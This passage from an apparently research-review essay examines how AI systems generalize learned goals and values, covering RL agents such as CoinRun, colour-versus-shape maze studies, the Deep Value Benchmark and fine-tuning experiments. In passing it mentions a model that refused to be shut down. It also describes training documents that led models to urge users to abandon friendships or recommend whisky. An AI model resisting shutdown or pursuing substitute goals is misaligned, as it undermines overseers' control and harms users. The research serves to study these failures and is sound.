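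As with images, the result depends on the embedding. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), two embedding models ranked the same pairs of idiom definitions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but one gave systematically higher scores, so the same cut-off kept very different numbers of pairs. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a similarity cut-off can't by itself distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity in meaning. In one of its experiments, a method for suppressing memorized text reduced exact copies, but the share of merely similar outputs rose from 30.7 to 35.6 percent.

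Researchers could adapt the data-copying test for images by setting aside a random sample of the examples before fine-tuning. Suppose 10 percent of the model's outputs score above 0.95, and so do 8 percent of the unused examples. Most of the apparent memorization would then be explained by how often new questions from that source score that high. Researchers could also set the threshold from the highest-scoring unused examples, as in the conformal test.

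Some of the matches would probably survive. Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced a question about the quotient of two polynomials with seven numbers between them. Even if each number had only ten possible values, a guess would get all seven right once in ten million attempts. But the model could have learned this question from an earlier stage of training, and Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled its earlier training data. The height problem would probably not survive. Barbero and colleagues count templates and patterns as memorization, so it needn't survive to count under their definition. Under the narrower definition used here, which requires information about a specific example, their tenfold figure mixes memorized examples with familiar types of question.

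The rise in probability after reinforcement learning needs a control too. A model that practises maths problems for thousands of steps may assign higher probability to all such problems, including those it never saw. Only a larger rise for the training questions than for unused ones would be evidence of memorization. The retraining result does not require copying, since new questions with good answers can also teach a model. Researchers could remove every output above 0.95, retrain, and measure how much performance is lost.

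### From stored examples to goals

Even if a control confirmed that a model had stored thousands of fine-tuning examples, its goal could still be compositional. The assistant might recite a training conversation about a biopsy word for word and still handle the fractured bone case by combining honesty with discretion. But an assistant that reproduces no training text may still follow the training example closest in theme, as the model that refused to be shut down may have done.

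The examples that Barbero and colleagues recovered are also weak evidence about a model's values. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any data chosen to improve a model's behaviour or skills, and most of the examples they print are maths and logic puzzles. The benchmarks in the retraining experiment mainly measure skills too. A model could regain all of its maths ability from extracted data and still end up with different values.

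There is some evidence that values depend on many examples at once. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked Olmo 3 through its training and found that its values changed most when it learned from example answers and from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They changed little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. When the researchers tried to predict the changes from the training data, 1 percent of it worked about as well as all of it. A value that depended on a few stored examples would be hard to predict from such a small sample. However, the researchers call their prediction results somewhat inconclusive, and a general shift towards or away from refusing could account for much of the predictions' success.

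To link memorization to learned goals, researchers would have to check whether memorized examples influence the model's behavior more than other examples do. They could find two groups of legal conversations that resemble the fracture case equally closely, one that the model has memorized and one that it hasn't, and retrain without each group in turn. If the model's answer changed only when they removed the memorized group, that would be good evidence that it relies on looking up stored cases. If the answer changed by the same amount either way, memorization probably didn't matter.

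When a model's fine-tuning data are secret, extraction can also help with tests of withheld combinations by revealing some of the combinations of values in the data. If an extracted conversation already combines a medical question with a legal confidence, the fracture case is not a fair test of composition. Finding no such conversation is much weaker evidence that the test is fair, because extraction recovers only some of the data.

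## Reinforcement learning agents offered new combinations of goal features

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as 10 points for reaching a coin. The program that learns is called an agent, and it learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training favours policies only for the reward they collect, so a policy that reaches the coin just because of where the coin happens to be earns as much reward as one directed at the coin.

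Researchers can train hundreds of small agents and control everything that appears in their training, which is impractical with large language models. They can place an agent between two objects it has never seen together and watch which one it goes to.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

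Both "move right" and "move to the wall" fit this behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

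To define goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes in a new environment:

- p(path | agent) averages the path's probability over agents that pursue each possible goal.
- p(path | device) averages it over policies that have no goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns low reward but its path is more probable for an agent pursuing a goal than for a device without one. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training. Its path was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device. Another policy got stuck when its starting point changed, and the method gave it only a 7 percent probability of being an agent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

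In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization became much rarer when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went to coins anywhere in the level. It seems to have learned a rule about coins, because if it had relied on resemblance to the training levels, it should have done worse as the coin moved farther away. Agents in a maze needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese placed in a region around one corner, and they kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

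### Colour against shape

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. This is a cue-conflict test like the one Dasgupta and colleagues used for classifiers. It can show which feature the agent follows, but not whether it can combine features.

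The preference for colour did not hold for all colours or all agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They noticed that shrinking the picture for the original agent had hidden lines about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects. Most of their agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

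This is probably because of how the agents receive colour. Each picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, an agent that learned to find the yellow line in the red grid can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees a green line exactly as it saw the yellow one. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents' choices between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Some of these networks may have used neither "colour" nor "shape", which are the researchers' categories.

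Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Twelve goals and 298 agents

Brown and Young ran a systematic version of the maze test. Their training goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which gives 12 objects. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Each training stage had a single goal and lasted 3 million steps.

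They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue goals in the second stage because the network should treat blue much like red. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

The test added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the number of objects to 24. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

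Few of these objects are withheld combinations in the sense used so far. An agent trained only on red crosses has seen one colour and one shape, so there is no new way to combine them. For an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, the blue cross and the red diamond are new combinations of colours and shapes it has already seen. Of the 108 agents, 48 had two goals with no feature in common.

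### Consistent preferences

Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices fit together. They gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If one feature leads another by 200 points, the agent should choose it 76 percent of the time. If the cross leads the ring by 200 points and the ring leads the circle by 200, the agent should choose the cross over the circle 91 percent of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

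The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 percent of the withheld pairs. Most agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, or even seen most of these objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

This result shows that the agents have consistent preferences, but it is not evidence of composition. A "withheld pair" is a pair of rival objects, and both objects appear in other pairs that the scores were fitted to. An agent could have 24 unrelated scores, with a high one for the blue ring and low ones for every other blue object and every other ring. It would pass this test perfectly, even though its score for the blue ring could not be predicted from its scores for other blue objects and other rings.

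### What lasts from earlier training

Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given feature to see what that feature contributed. Shape usually had more effect than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds.

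Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one developed less. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they didn't.

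Each training sequence used only one random seed, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that a single agent could be misleading, so the averages over many sequences are safer evidence. The two studies' opposite findings on colour and shape conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different objects, colours and networks.

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

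Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone, without observing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. List an object's features φ as ten zeros and ones, for four colours and six shapes.
2. Calculate the object's value, V = φ · Sw. Here w holds the agent's 10 numbers. S is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how fast each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another.
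3. Turn values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A is e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Start w at the same small value for every feature and change it in 100 small steps, each of which increases P + τh(P). P is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
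5. For a second stage, continue from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Adjust S, τ and the starting value until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Without a distractor, step 4 pushes the value of the training goal towards 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is about 1.4. At that value, the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81 percent of the time.

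A simplified case shows how this produces the effects of earlier training. Suppose all features start at zero, are learned equally fast and don't affect one another. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its value starts at 0.7 because of red, so training adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
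|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the second row, red has grown stronger, the cross has gained only half as much as it does alone, and the diamond has kept its value. Swapping the stages swaps the values of the cross and the diamond. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the order of the stages would not matter.

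The fitted S also accounts for the differences between features. Starting from zero, training on a red cross assigns about two thirds of the goal's value to the cross shape. Training on a red diamond assigns about 44 percent to the diamond shape, which fits that agent's preference for red objects.

### How well the predictions fit

The loss below measures how far the predicted proportions are from the observed ones. It is zero for perfect predictions.

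| Basis of the prediction | Fitted numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One score per object | 24 per agent | 0.092 |
| One value per colour and per shape | 10 per agent | 0.125 |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 for all agents together | 0.151 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 57 | 0.153 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 57 | 0.204 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | none | 0.368 |

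The row with 24 scores measures consistency, as does the 89.73 percent. The first evidence of composition is in the row below it, where an object's value must be the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. That restriction keeps 88 percent of the improvement over equal chances. However, part of the improvement may only reflect how often an agent reaches neither object, which is weak evidence about colour or shape.

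Some of what the sum misses could be special values for particular combinations, or the 24 scores could be fitting chance variation. Brown and Young also tried a version of their method that gave pairs of features their own values but left out the effects of one feature on another. Its loss of 0.161 was worse than the main model's, but better than the 0.177 of an additive version that also left out those effects. The additive version did better when the comparison covered only the choice between the two objects, so the evidence for special combinations is mixed.

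The predictions from training sequences are stronger evidence, because they don't use the choices of the agents they predict. When the researchers withheld a quarter of the sequences from the fitting, the loss on those sequences was 0.153, almost the same as before. They also tested the method on kinds of training left out of the fitting. The method predicted two-stage agents with a loss of 0.185 when fitted only to one-stage agents, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances. It predicted agents with distractors with a loss of 0.154 when fitted only to agents without them, compared with 0.366 for equal chances.

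Across all the data, the method picked the more popular object in 87.7 percent of pairs that weren't near-ties. This fell to 79.0 percent when the comparison included only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Ignoring order hardly raised the loss, so order mattered in particular cases but explained little of the overall variation.

### Composition or resemblance

The success of an additive model doesn't settle whether the agents compose goal features. Brown and Young show that, starting from zero, training on a goal raises the value of any other object in proportion to its similarity to that goal, where S determines how much each shared feature counts. The same equation therefore describes both an agent that values red and values crosses and an agent that pursues whatever most resembles a red cross. The kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld have the same property.

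Tests of two-stage agents could distinguish some versions of the two ideas. Suppose the agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses must choose between a blue cross and a blue ring. If it judges each object only by the nearest goal from training, it should be indifferent, because each object shares one feature with its nearest goal. If it adds up the values of features, it should prefer the blue cross. Both predictions assume, as in the simplified table, that all features count equally. Every agent faced such pairs among the 276 it was given, but Brown and Young report averages over features, which don't isolate these pairs. A preference for the blue cross would also fit an agent that adds up each object's resemblance to both earlier goals.

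The additive form also limits what the experiment can show about more complicated goals. No sum of colour and shape values can represent a clear rule such as wanting red crosses and blue rings but no other red or blue objects. Brown and Young acknowledge that their assumption suits their objects but may fail for goals with a different structure.

### Training on levels that separate two goals

Designers can include training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute require different behavior, but such levels may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how rare they can be.

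Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and the intended and substitute goals differ in 1 percent of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training can stop once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. The paper proves that, in general, an agent can pass training while pursuing only the substitute when the share of levels where the goals differ is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average score.

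The proposed remedy is to train against the worst case. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable score minus its own. Another part of the training program, the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse in a maze goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary will find levels with the cheese elsewhere. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible also scores within 0.02 of the best on any mixture of levels, so it can't do badly by pursuing the wrong goal.

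Real training only approximates this. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the corner, and ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when only 1 percent of levels did. In another maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and ordinary training worked when just 1 percent of levels had it elsewhere.

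The third environment followed an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Those agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chest, although they needed only half. In the third environment, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best achievable score from the best score so far, and agents seldom opened many chests by luck in levels with few chests. With exact regret, a method that also edited levels worked at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

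The adversary can only use separating levels that its level generator can produce, and the reward must be right on those levels.

An agent can also avoid the wrong goal without composing the right one. The researchers tested some of their mice in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Several found it in only some positions, and their success rate rose with better methods and more separating levels. A mouse that had fully learned "go to the cheese" would have found it in every position it could reach.

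### Agents told a new goal

Agents can carry out new composite goals surprisingly well when someone states the goal. Much of this work uses temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that unfold over time, such as "pick up a crate and don't put it down until you reach region B". In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) translate each instruction into a sequence of conditions to meet and to avoid. Their network represents a condition by adding up learned codes for simple facts, such as "carrying a crate" and "in region B", so part of the composition is built into the network's design.

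The agents trained on conditions that joined at most two facts with "and", then were tested on six tasks whose conditions joined three. Their success rates ranged from 77 to 97 percent, compared with 4 to 78 percent for two earlier designs. The agents also trained on sequences of at most two conditions and still did well on sequences of up to 12.

Agents that carry out an instruction one part at a time can fail on tasks that require looking ahead. The method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) works this way, and it averaged 93 percent success on a set of navigation tasks where an earlier method never succeeded. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a room where entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear. On three tasks that required looking ahead, it succeeded 49 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 94 percent for their own agents, which take later steps into account.

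An agent can also collect reward without following its instructions, for example by reaching every object quickly. To test for this in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) gave agents two kinds of new instructions. Reliable instructions pointed to an object with a reward, and deceptive ones to an object with a penalty. An agent that only navigates well should score about the same with both, so only a much higher score with reliable instructions counts as evidence of understanding. Some agents passed, including on new instructions with "not", after training on about six instructions, but only if the layout of the network's visual layers matched the grid of the game.

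The composite goal here is an input, like the preferences that Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks, so these results don't show how a learned goal extends to new situations. An instructed agent also has a learned goal, which might be to satisfy the instruction or to reach whatever kind of object usually earned reward, much as a language model might learn to pursue reward itself. Testing that goal requires situations in which satisfying the instruction differs from reaching the usual source of reward, as in León and colleagues' deceptive condition.

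Failure to carry out a stated goal is also poor evidence about learned goals. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict the result of each action so that a separate planner can choose what to do. They trained the models on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target, then gave the planner the new task of moving the agent around while avoiding the block. Every position and action was familiar from the recordings, but many of the combinations were rare. In the recordings, an agent far from the block almost always moved towards it, so a model could predict that movement whatever action the planner proposed. Several kinds of model, including some that received exact positions instead of pictures, did much worse on new tasks. The planner had the right goal throughout, and the errors came from the models' predictions of what its actions would do.

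## Separating a value from the style that accompanied it

If an agent trained to reach a yellow line has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, its choice gives some evidence of whether it learned to follow colour or shape. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a similar choice, with a value and a style in place of colour and shape.

The model reads about a user who repeatedly chose between two AI assistants. The one the user picked always had the same value and style, and the other always had a different value and style. The test question swaps the styles, and the model has to predict which assistant the user would pick.

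### One trial

In one trial, the user works in law and prefers assistants that avoid harm and report often:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Every example | Avoids harm, frequent updates (chosen) | Corrects past errors, updates only when necessary |
| Test question | Avoids harm, updates only when necessary | Corrects past errors, frequent updates |

Each option is a sentence or two of ordinary prose, and their order varies. In the test question, the user needs an assistant to draft messages to colleagues. A model that predicts the first option has followed the value, and one that predicts the second has followed the style.

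The deep value generalization rate is the share of swapped questions on which the model follows the value:

rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions on swapped questions

A rate of 1 means the model always follows the value, 0 means it always follows the style, and 0.5 means it favours neither overall.

The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as security and tradition. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined these values with 20 pairs of styles in eight settings, including healthcare and finance. They sampled 400 combinations, wrote 10 test questions for each, and asked them after 5, 20 and 40 examples, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers, or 97 percent of the total.

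### Nine models that followed the style

The average rate was 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Condition | Average rate |
|---|---|
| 5 examples | 0.31 |
| 20 examples | 0.30 |
| 40 examples | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.25 |
| Instruction to go by the user's underlying values | 0.33 |

The last two rows come from a smaller sample of about 1,300 questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning lowered the rate because the models' written rationales often mentioned the style.

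Larger models had slightly lower rates on average, but not in every case. Llama 3's rate was 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher rate than its smaller version. The rate depended more on which value the user preferred than on the number of examples. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, which means considering everyone's welfare.

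All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published run on newer ones. The closest recent evidence concerns a different pair of cues. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. OLMo3-32B got such questions right 81 percent of the time at one point in its initial training, never at a slightly later point, and 81.7 percent of the time soon after that. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. If preferences between a value and a style are as unstable, a rate measured on one version of a model may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

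### What people could do

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three checks with human participants. In the first, people rated whether each pair of options differed in a deep value or a shallow preference. With undecided ratings excluded, they agreed with the researchers 91 percent of the time for the values and styles in the final benchmark. In the second, people learned which value a user preferred and predicted the matching option in 91 percent of 200 trials. In the third, people matched descriptions of the intended values and styles to the correct options in 98 percent of 210 trials.

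Language models scored 95 percent on the second task and 99 percent on the third. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize a value when someone names it but struggle to infer it from a user's choices.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The second and third tasks kept the original pairings, so the value and the style never conflicted. No person took the swapped test, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30. People who saw only the user's choices might also have followed the style.

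### Why following the style is not an error

The correct answer to 68 − 60 is 8, whatever pattern came before it, but the lawyer's choices have no single correct explanation. A wish to avoid harm and a wish for frequent updates explain them equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that we can't always expect a model to predict the choice that fits the value.

Style is often a real reason for a choice. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much users care about features such as links, emoji and tables in a chatbot's answers, and found that tastes for these features varied so widely that many users had the opposite taste from the average user. If a model's data show someone choosing frequent updates 40 times, those choices are good evidence that the person will choose them again.

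The wording of the options may also make the style easier to notice than the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a language model write the options and told it never to name either value, but they set no such limit on the styles. In the legal trial, the options mention "frequent updates" or feedback "only when absolutely necessary", which is almost the definition of the style. The values are harder to tell apart. One of the chosen assistants cross-checks information to avoid legal risks, while the alternative finds and corrects inaccuracies, and a lawyer could reasonably think that both prevent harm. People in the human checks had the names and definitions of the values, but the models in the main test didn't.

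With other pairs of cues, language models favour the more meaningful one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of design to test two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, for example, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The test then used cases such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions generally labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by subject, length or final punctuation mark. The low rates on the Deep Value Benchmark are therefore evidence about these values and styles, as the benchmark words them, and don't show that models generally favour superficial cues.

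Si and colleagues also found that when they told the later version of GPT-3 to use a feature it usually neglected, it followed that feature about 55 percent of the time, up from 31 percent. The instruction in the Deep Value Benchmark raised the average rate by only 0.03, but it just told the model to go by the user's "underlying values and not their shallow preferences", so the model still had to work out what those values were.

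### The same rate from different rules

A low rate doesn't show that a model lacks a rule for combining parts. Suppose a model gives each option a score by adding v points if it has the preferred value and s points if it has the preferred style. On a swapped question, the probability that it follows the value is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s − v))

This is 0.30 whenever s exceeds v by about 0.85. Two quite different models meet that condition:

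| Model | v | s | Follows the value on swapped questions | Picks the usual combination on unswapped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the value | 0 | 0.85 | 30% | 70% |
| Uses both | 2 | 2.85 | 30% | 99% |

The second model has learned the value and combines it with the style, but gives the style a little more weight. The rate can't distinguish this model from one that has learned nothing about the value, but new questions with the original pairings could, as the last column shows.

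Lookup could produce the same rate. Each option in a swapped question shares either the value or the style with the options the user chose. A model that copies the choice from the most similar example will therefore follow whichever part makes the wording more alike. That would often be the style, because phrases about updates recur in almost every example.

The Deep Value Benchmark is a cue-conflict test, so to separate rules from resemblance, researchers would need the partial-exposure test that Dasgupta and colleagues used. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave language models this test in a prompt, using made-up labels for coloured shapes. A model with 70 billion parameters generalized partly by rule, and one with 1 billion almost entirely by resemblance. Larger models can therefore be better at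 applying rules and still score lower on the benchmark, since a model that consistently applies a rule about style will score close to zero.

### Predicting a user's choice

The benchmark tests how well a model predicts what the user would choose. A model could correctly predict that a lawyer wants frequent updates without being disposed to give them. The rate is evidence about the model's beliefs about users, which matters for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, but it doesn't directly measure what the model's own behaviour aims at.

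Asking a model about its preferences doesn't fully separate its values from its style. *STONIC* (2026) describes a case in which GLM-4.7 gave one response the highest rating, chose a different one when it had to pick between two, and wrote about safety and control when it answered freely. Each result supports a different claim about the model's values, so a swapped test of a learned goal would have to score the behaviour itself, such as how often the assistant sends updates.

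The examples are also in the prompt, so they leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them. This difference may affect how a model generalizes. When Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data, the models generalized entirely by rule from what they learned in training, but by resemblance from examples in the prompt.

### Principles supplied at the time of use

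A designer can state a value so that the model doesn't have to infer it, but the model may still fail to apply it to new cases. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to apply stated principles. Each model receives a list of principles with the user's request. It drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles, decides whether to revise it and gives a final answer.

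The researchers started with 157 principles that people had proposed for AI, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. They used 125 for training and 16 for validation, and withheld the other 16 for testing. Training had two stages:

1. The model learned the format from examples, most of whose steps GPT-4.1 had written. Each example used a random selection of 8 to 15 training principles.
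2. Reinforcement learning rewarded revisions that another language model judged better than the draft. It also penalized drafts that were worse than the original model's answers, so the model couldn't earn rewards by writing a poor draft and then fixing it.

For the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of answers and chose the one that followed the principles better. The ranges below cover the five models:

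| Principles | Wins against the original model with the same principles | Wins against the original model prompted to criticize and revise |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 82.5% to 94.7% | 66.8% to 86.9% |
| Finance | 51.5% to 82.4% | 57.2% to 80.2% |
| Medicine | 63.0% to 90.5% | 59.9% to 86.3% |

Only the lowest win rate, for Mistral 7B in finance, was statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. In a smaller check, a majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3 percent of comparisons, while Claude preferred it in 91.3 percent, so Claude's judgments may slightly overstate the trained models' advantage. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those of the models prompted to revise. Length probably doesn't explain the wins, because the win rates changed little when Bell and colleagues counted only comparisons where the trained model's answer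 was shorter.

Some of the advantage comes from revising more often. When the trained and prompted models both revised their drafts, the win rates ranged from 55.0 to 82.9 percent, and the two OLMo models no longer had a clear advantage.

The finance and medicine results are better evidence of generalization than the results on withheld principles. Bell and colleagues split one pool of principles at random, so a withheld principle may be nearly the same as one used in training, much as SCAN's random test commands contained little that was new. The finance and medicine principles come from professional ethics, and training included neither field. But the judge considered the whole list of principles at once and decided only which answer was better. The win rates don't show how the models handle a case like the missed fracture, where honesty and confidentiality apply to different parts of the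 same answer.

As with instructed agents, the learned goal could be to satisfy the stated principles or to write whatever a judge would prefer. One way to test whether a model will follow any principle it receives is to give it a list of harmful ones. When Bell and colleagues did this, the models complied with harmful requests in at most 0.4 percent of cases, both before and after the new training. An aversion to such requests, retained from earlier training, apparently outweighed the list in the prompt.

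## Training examples that fit more than one value

What a model retains from earlier training can also determine which value it learns from new examples. Fine-tuning examples often fit several values equally well, as the conversations from clinics and law firms did, so two models can learn different values from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this result in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

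A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on varied generated documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. It then trains on conversations that demonstrate the intended behaviour.

### Two models and one set of cheeses

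Li and colleagues started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet been fine-tuned. Their fine-tuning examples were conversations in which the assistant expresses tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes are consistent with a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or no wider value at all.

One copy of the model first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American culture. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Averaged over four training runs, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that trained on the documents and then on general instructions instead of the cheese conversations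 showed these values more weakly, so the conversations also contributed to the effect.

The two copies of the model had identical cheese conversations, so if each answered a question about transport by finding the most similar cheese conversation and repeating its choice, they would agree. Nearest-example lookup over the cheese data therefore can't explain why their answers differed.

It could do so only if the documents changed which things the model treats as similar. After training on documents about affordability, a model might represent cream cheese as close to a second-hand bicycle, while after training on the other documents it might represent cream cheese as close to baseball. But this kind of similarity depends on a feature, such as affordability, that recurs across cheeses, bicycles and paintings. The model would then have learned a unit, even if it still compared each new case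 with old ones.

A more serious alternative is that the model copies the attitude in whichever added document most resembles the question. A question about a cheap car is closer to a document about an assistant that values affordable things than to any conversation about Brie. The cheese conversations might only have taught the model to answer as the assistant in the added documents would.

### Associations without a reason

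Training documents can link two behaviours even when no value connects them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They trained models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck. The models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

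The researchers did the same with two other characters. Across the three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared with the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. It appeared in only 0 to 10 percent of answers when they fine-tuned the smaller model on a similar behaviour that the documents hadn't described, such as explaining science like a teacher.

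A taste for rubber ducks doesn't logically imply any view of friendship. The models had apparently learned that the two behaviours belong to one character, and training on the first brought out the second. In the cheese experiment, the models could likewise have treated a taste for cream cheese as a sign of a character that also likes cheap cars.

These links can form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on rubber-duck explanations then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document mentioned both behaviours. Copying from the single closest document can't produce this result, because the model has to connect at least two sets of documents. However, linking behaviours through a chain of associations is different from having a rule for weighing one value against another.

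### Rules described and rules demonstrated

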